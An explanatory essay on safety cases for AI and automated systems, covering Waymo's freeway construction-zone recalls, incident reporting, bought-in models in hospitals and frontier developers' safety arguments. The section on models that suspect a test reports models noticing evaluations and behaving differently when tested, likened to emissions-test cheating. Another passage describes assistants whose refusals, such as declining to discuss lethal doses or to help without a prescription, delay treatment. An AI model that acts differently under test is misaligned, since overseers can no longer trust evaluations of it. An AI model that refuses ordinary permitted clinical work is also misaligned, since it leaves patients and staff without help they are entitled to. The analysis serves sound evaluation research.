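Some assumptions in the safety case can be refuted without statistics. One is that nobody steps into the truck's path less than three metres ahead, and a single logged instance is enough to refute it.

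Refuting a claim can take far less data than supporting it. The truck's maker would need three million failure-free hours to support a SIL 2 claim. But a fleet that met the SIL 2 limit would have at most about a 1 percent chance of a dangerous failure in its first 10,000 hours, so one such failure in that period would be strong evidence that the claim is wrong. A hundred trucks would complete those hours after 100 hours each.

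The engineers then have to restrict the truck's operation, correct the fault, or find an argument that doesn't depend on the claim. Raising the threshold until the alarm stops isn't a fix, because the claim would still be false.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Neowin gives the early chronology from Waymo's recall report. There was one such event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

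Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. From 16 June it installed software meant to detect construction zones and avoid entering them, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

After the cars returned to the freeways, eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had marked off with cones. The next day, another car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing the traffic. Waymo says none of the autumn closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

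On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite the corrective action after May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway trips in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

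On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had corrected before filing. The other concerned the closed lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a solution at the end of November. Its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

Before the cars returned to the freeways, Waymo knew of at least 13 entries into construction zones and had written software to prevent more. Its own committee acted in the spring, but the state ordered the restriction in November. The June software didn't prevent the October incidents, whatever tests Waymo had run on it. Three days were too few to show whether the November update helped, but the entries on 9 November refuted any claim that the cars now stayed out of closed lanes.

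The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* inferred that new vans with the sixth-generation system should not be affected. The November recall covered both generations, so having a different version from the one recalled in June was not evidence that the new vans were safe.

California's restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Ordinary driving would provide that evidence slowly. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days, so by the 3/p rule Waymo would need two weeks of similar driving without an incident just to show that the rate had fallen, and about 20 weeks to show a tenfold improvement. Incidents also cluster, since one confusing closure can mislead several cars in a night, so it makes sense to count each closure, rather than each car,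 as one trial.

Waymo could learn faster by staging closures on a test track, with cones missing, knocked over or far apart, and by replaying recordings from the autumn incidents. Testers should withhold some of these layouts from the developers, so that the software can't pass just by handling known cases. Waymo's low crash rate on city streets can't replace these tests, because that rate excludes freeways.

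### Do rapid updates make a fleet safer?

A software correction can improve thousands of cars, unlike a lesson that one human driver learns from a mistake. In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a garage, and many never do. Waymo owns its fleet, so it can correct every car without waiting for anyone, sometimes long before the recall paperwork is filed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), a filing with the federal vehicle safety regulator, dates from May but covers software that Waymo had begun to replace the previous November.

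An update can spread a new fault just as widely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns Waymo cars that moved off before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. It covers only software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which suggests that the August update introduced the fault. The chronology begins on 22 September, 33 days after the August release, with an event that Waymo found through its own monitoring. The November release came 44 days later.

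Waymo could limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few cars first, but a rare fault could easily go unnoticed in so few cars. Every version therefore also needs to pass a fixed set of tests for known dangers, such as driving near school buses.

Rapid updates work best when engineers understand a fault and can test the correction. For the closed lanes, Waymo could update its cars quickly but lacked evidence that its correction worked. In such a case, the most reliable fleet-wide update is one that narrows the operational design domain. Waymo did this for freeways, and also modified the scope of its operations when its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). A car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, so nobody has to show that it recognises cones. However,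 passengers lose a service and the cars spend more time on other roads.

### What incident reports miss

A database that records only crashes would miss Waymo's autumn closed-lane incidents. Several had occurred before the state acted, and it may have been partly luck that they caused no harm. Tracking near misses can expose a fault before anyone gets hurt, but somebody has to define a near miss and collect the records.

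In medicine, a wrong output may never become an incident. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events, and how they will link adverse events to particular updates. If every cancer the skin program missed in the test had led to an incident report, reports would have fallen from 105 to 79 after the retraining update, and managers would have seen an improvement. To discover that the retrained program missed ten more cancers on darker skin, they would need each report to include the patient's skin type, the software version and the model's output.

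Many incident forms are designed for human mistakes. If a doctor relies on the program and sends a patient home, the hospital may record a delayed diagnosis without mentioning the program. If one update caused twenty such cases at twenty hospitals, each hospital could treat its own case as an individual doctor's error. Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider will struggle to establish either if nobody recorded that the system was in use.

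Incident counts also need a denominator. Five misses by the truck's detector are alarming in 500 encounters but reassuring in five million, so the operator has to log ordinary encounters as well.

If a truck hits a worker in a side aisle, the accident form may record only that the worker stepped out. The engineers also need the picture, the detector's output and version, the truck's speed, and the distance at which the worker appeared. If the worker appeared five metres away, the accident would count against Claim 3, and the developers would have to examine the detector. The assumption under Claim 1 would be false if the distance was two metres, and the truck would need to approach the junction more slowly.

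## General-purpose models in safety-related work

The truck's developers can investigate an accident because they trained the detector and kept the records. A hospital, railway or electricity company that builds on a *general-purpose model* has no such records because another company trained the model. A general-purpose model is usually a large language model, trained for many uses rather than one specified function. The *integrator*, the organisation that builds a product around the model, typically sends text to the supplier's computers and gets text back.

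For example, a hospital might give its nurses an assistant that answers questions about drug doses. When a nurse asks how much of an antibiotic to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms, the hospital's software finds the relevant pages of its drug guide and sends them to the model with the question. The main hazard is a plausible but wrong dose, such as 1,500 milligrams instead of 150.

### Bought-in software under IEC 62304

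Medical device makers have used other companies' software for decades. IEC 62304, the medical software standard, has rules for *software of unknown provenance*, which is software developed for general use rather than for the device, or software without adequate development records. A general-purpose model fits both descriptions.

The device maker must state what the software has to do, work out how a failure could hurt a patient, and keep control of the version in use. It doesn't have to obtain the missing records. The rules in this table all apply to the two higher safety classes, B and C.

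| What the device maker must do | Bought-in database program | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Record the supplier and exact version | The version number identifies a fixed copy | The supplier may change the model, or the filters around it |
| State what the software must do | "Return every record with this patient number" | "Give the right dose" covers endless questions in ordinary language |
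| Check the supplier's published list of faults | Each entry describes when a bug appears | The supplier describes tendencies, such as inventing facts, that could affect any answer |
| Treat failures and unexpected results as possible causes of harm | A missing record or a crash | Any fluent but wrong answer |
| Assess updates before adopting them | The old version stays until tests are complete | The supplier may withdraw the old version first |

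These rules work reasonably well for a database because its job is narrow enough to test and its bugs are mostly repeatable. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists updates outside the owner's control among the reasons conventional safety cases fit AI badly. An integrator can avoid this problem by running a downloaded model on its own computers, or by paying for a fixed version that the supplier must give long notice before withdrawing.

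Even with a frozen model, the hospital lacks other evidence it needs. It can't check whether its test questions were in the training data, so the model may have memorised the answers. It doesn't know how much the model learned about newborns or kidney disease. If a new version gives different answers, the hospital can't find out why.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required most suppliers of general-purpose models to tell integrators about a model's capabilities, limits and training data, though suppliers may protect trade secrets. Such a summary helps an integrator choose a model but is much less useful to an assessor, who would need the underlying records.

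### A developer's safety case and a hospital's

Some developers already write safety cases, or something close to them, for their most capable (*frontier*) models. These mostly concern catastrophes that a model might cause, or help somebody cause, in any of its uses. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential 2024 framework with four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe.

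Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a long argument about *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Its numbered claims include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It also claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", which resembles a conventional engineer's claim that the list of hazards is complete.

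The hospital needs to support a different claim, that the assistant is acceptably safe for answering nurses' dose questions on particular wards. The developer's argument could be sound and still not support this claim. For example, a developer could easily make an inability argument for a small model that has learned almost no biology, because the model can't help anyone make a weapon, but the same lack of knowledge would make it a very unreliable source of doses.

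The same test result can even count in favour of one safety case and against the other.

| Test result | For the developer | For the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't plan a biological attack | Supports the claim that catastrophic risk is low | Has no bearing on doses |
| The model refuses to discuss lethal doses | Suggests that its safeguards work | Is a hazard when a nurse is treating an overdose |
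| The model completes a hard task in one attempt out of ten | Shows that it has the capability | Shows that it is far too unreliable |

An electricity company would have the same difficulty with a control-room assistant. Suppose a storm sets off 400 alarms in ten minutes and the assistant shows the operator the five it ranks highest. If it leaves out an overloaded line, the operator may send more power down that line. This could happen even if the developer has excellent evidence that the model won't help attackers. The company has to find out three things that depend on the control room as well as the model: how often the assistant omits an important alarm, whether the operator can still see the full list, and how much time the operator has to check it.

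A developer's safety case is still useful to an integrator. Habli and colleagues compare dangerous capabilities to a common-cause failure, because they matter whatever the application. If a model hid its behaviour during tests, for example, no hospital could rely on its own tests of the model. The developer is also better placed to look for this concealment, since it can examine the model's training and internal workings.

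### The critique from established practice

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise frontier safety cases for using the name of an established practice without most of its methods. Their main complaint is that much of the frontier work concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, whereas engineers are supposed to start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system goes out of use. The argument for release is roughly that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find enough to matter.

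Manufacturers test aircraft engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of design decisions engineers made years earlier. For a language model, similar decisions might include removing weapons-related material from the training data, or rejecting a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also find too little conventional risk management. They want developers to keep a hazard log, record what they did about each hazard, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. They point out that one published template links evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument for how the evidence supports the claim.

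Feakins and colleagues argue that developers who justify safety cases by pointing to the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation have to use the methods behind that record. This is a good objection to the justification, but it doesn't show that the older methods would work for frontier models. There is little evidence for those methods even in nuclear power and aviation.

Developers have several reasons for departing from established practice:

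- **They can't design to a specification.** An engine designer chooses a blade's shape to meet a known load. Model developers train on huge amounts of text and find out afterwards what the model can do, as Lee and colleagues explain. Testing therefore has to carry more of the argument.
- **They don't know the setting.** The same model may write poetry and summarise alarms. A developer can't list the hazards of every control room, so it looks for capabilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere.
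- **Some older methods don't fit.** Feakins and colleagues accept that formal verification and many quantitative methods will probably struggle with such large and unpredictable systems.

The first two reasons justify a different kind of safety case, but developers should still record their decisions during training. Developers are moving in that direction. Anthropic's argument covers its training processes, experience with earlier models and monitoring of internal use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which people try to expose bad behaviour.

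To illustrate what they would prefer, Feakins and colleagues start from the goal that a frontier system doesn't lead to a catastrophe, then consider two hazardous events: the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, and the model behaving well only to conceal other aims. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. Their example is more systematic than a set of release tests, but they use placeholders for the results, such as "an X% decrease" in harmful answers, and don't work out how large X would have to be.

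Other industries use safety integrity levels (SILs) to answer that question. Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent in AI developers' thresholds, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which require stronger safeguards as models become more capable. But each developer sets its own thresholds, and unlike SILs, they don't specify a permitted failure rate.

### What benchmark and capability tests establish

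Integrators often choose a model by its *benchmark* scores, which are results on a fixed set of questions that anyone can use to compare models. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 medical exam questions correctly, that is good evidence that it would get about 95 percent of similar questions right under similar conditions, and a good reason to prefer it to a model that scores 60 percent.

The hospital can't turn that score into a rate of dangerous advice, because some of the 50 wrong answers might be harmless and others could kill. Exam questions normally include every fact a doctor needs, but a busy nurse may forget to mention that the child has kidney disease. The exam also tested the model alone, while the assistant includes the hospital's instructions to the model, search software and a drug guide. If the search finds the drug guide's page for adults, even a model with a perfect exam score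 may give a child an adult dose.

*Capability tests* are even less relevant to the hospital's question of how often the assistant fails on an ordinary night shift. Habli and colleagues use the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the British and American governments' AI institutes tested before its release in 2024. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Testers in such evaluations try to discover the most a model can do, because one success may be enough for an attacker.

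To find out how often an assistant gives dangerous answers, a hospital has to test the whole assistant on questions like those its nurses ask. By the 3/p rule, to claim fewer than one dangerous answer in 10,000, the hospital must test 30,000 separate questions without getting a dangerous answer. If a pharmacist needs a minute to check each answer, checking them all takes 500 hours, and a new version of the model would require another 500.

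A conventional program that blocks any dose outside the limits in the drug guide could greatly reduce the testing needed. If the program catches 99 of every 100 dangerous answers, the model can be allowed one dangerous answer in 100, and the hospital needs only 300 questions to test whether the model meets that limit. The hospital would also need evidence that the program works as claimed. The program should take the child's weight from the patient's record, not from the model's reply, because a wrong weight in the reply could make both the dose and the check wrong. The program would not catch a normal dose of the wrong drug.

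### Models that suspect a test

Unlike the truck's detector, a language model can pick up clues that its situation is artificial, such as an oddly convenient file or a patient with an unlikely name. In 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This Chinese news report covers the December findings in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

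A test result therefore supports a claim about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and an integrator has to justify that assumption. Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. cheema (2026) makes this distinction in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for this model, but cheema criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

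Safety tests can make a model look worse than it does in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use. The tests gave models long tasks in which they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models handled these less well in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

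An integrator therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a few points from every score. The hospital could instead have pharmacists check a random sample of answers that nurses received in ordinary use, and compare their error rate with the rate in its tests. A large gap, whatever its cause, would mean the tests are poor evidence. But this check needs real patients, so the hospital should start with questions where a second person already checks the dose.

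Car regulators have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them, and European authorities now also measure emissions on the road. Investigators were eventually able to find the code responsible, but a language model that behaves differently when tested may have no such code to find.

### Joining the two levels

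Habli and colleagues propose the BIG Argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"), which uses four linked arguments to connect a developer's evidence with the safety of a particular use. For the dose assistant, these arguments might cover the following.

- **Ethics:** whether patients and staff share the benefits and risks fairly. An assistant that saves time on adult wards but makes more mistakes with children might fail here.
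- **The system:** the hazards on the ward and the measures against them, including the dose-checking program and the nurses.
- **The model for a specific purpose:** the data, training and tests for answering dose questions.
- **The general-purpose model:** the supplier's evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

The system argument depends on how people work in practice. In intensive care, for example, written rules may require a prescription before a nurse gives a drug. Habli and colleagues describe a study which found that in emergencies doctors sometimes ask nurses to start the drug first, and the doctors write the prescription afterwards. An assistant that refused to help without a prescription would follow the rule but delay urgent treatment, a hazard the supplier couldn't discover by testing the model.

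The BIG Argument also requires engineers to trace each hazard down to a technical requirement. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can be dangerous. On 2,160 stored cases, the model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute 35 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the doctors. The researchers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a penalty to its training loss:

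penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for small changes and grows with larger ones, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8 percent of cases. That is still more than twice the doctors' rate, and the reduction doesn't show that patients would do better. But the researchers identified a clinical hazard, changed the training to reduce it and measured the result.

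An integrator usually can't do the same with a supplier's model. The integrator can rewrite the model's instructions, provide better reference pages, perhaps train the model a little further, or block dangerous answers after the model produces them. Most of the hospital's safety argument must therefore rest on the system around the model.

The BIG Argument has a gap because it lets a system argument rest on either a purpose-specific or a general-purpose model argument, and makes the link between those two optional. The general-purpose argument is about avoiding unacceptable outcomes from a model's capabilities, so a hospital could complete it without showing that the assistant gives correct doses. The purpose-specific argument should be compulsory for any safety-related function. Habli and colleagues also illustrate the levels with different systems, including a dressing robot, a wildfire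 satellite and Claude. They never follow one product through all four arguments, though they do call for case studies.

Lee and colleagues at Australia's national science agency sort the claims in a safety case into three types, the arguments into five and the evidence into seven, and provide templates for combining them. They also describe patterns for four common problems: capabilities that developers discover only by testing, questions without an agreed correct answer, frequent updates, and decisions based on a threshold. A shared vocabulary would help assessors, because two companies can currently mean different things by a "robust" model.

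For questions without an agreed answer, one of their patterns compares the new system with the existing one. The electricity company could argue that its assistant omits important alarms no more often than the software it replaces. European rail engineers may also justify a change by comparing it with a similar system, but only if that system has already proved acceptably safe in use. Lee and colleagues observe that many of the systems used as baselines for AI never had formal certification. Performing no worse than an uncertified system may be a reason to switch, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

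One proposal for handling updates is software that revises the safety case after each round of tests, with outside bodies to validate it and a registry of approved versions. This would save clerical work and make it harder to lose track of which model the evidence describes. Someone would still have to reread the argument, because tests can miss dangerous changes. For example, if a new version of the model gives doses per day where the old one gave them per injection, its test score might not change, but a nurse used to the old version could give a whole day's dose at once.
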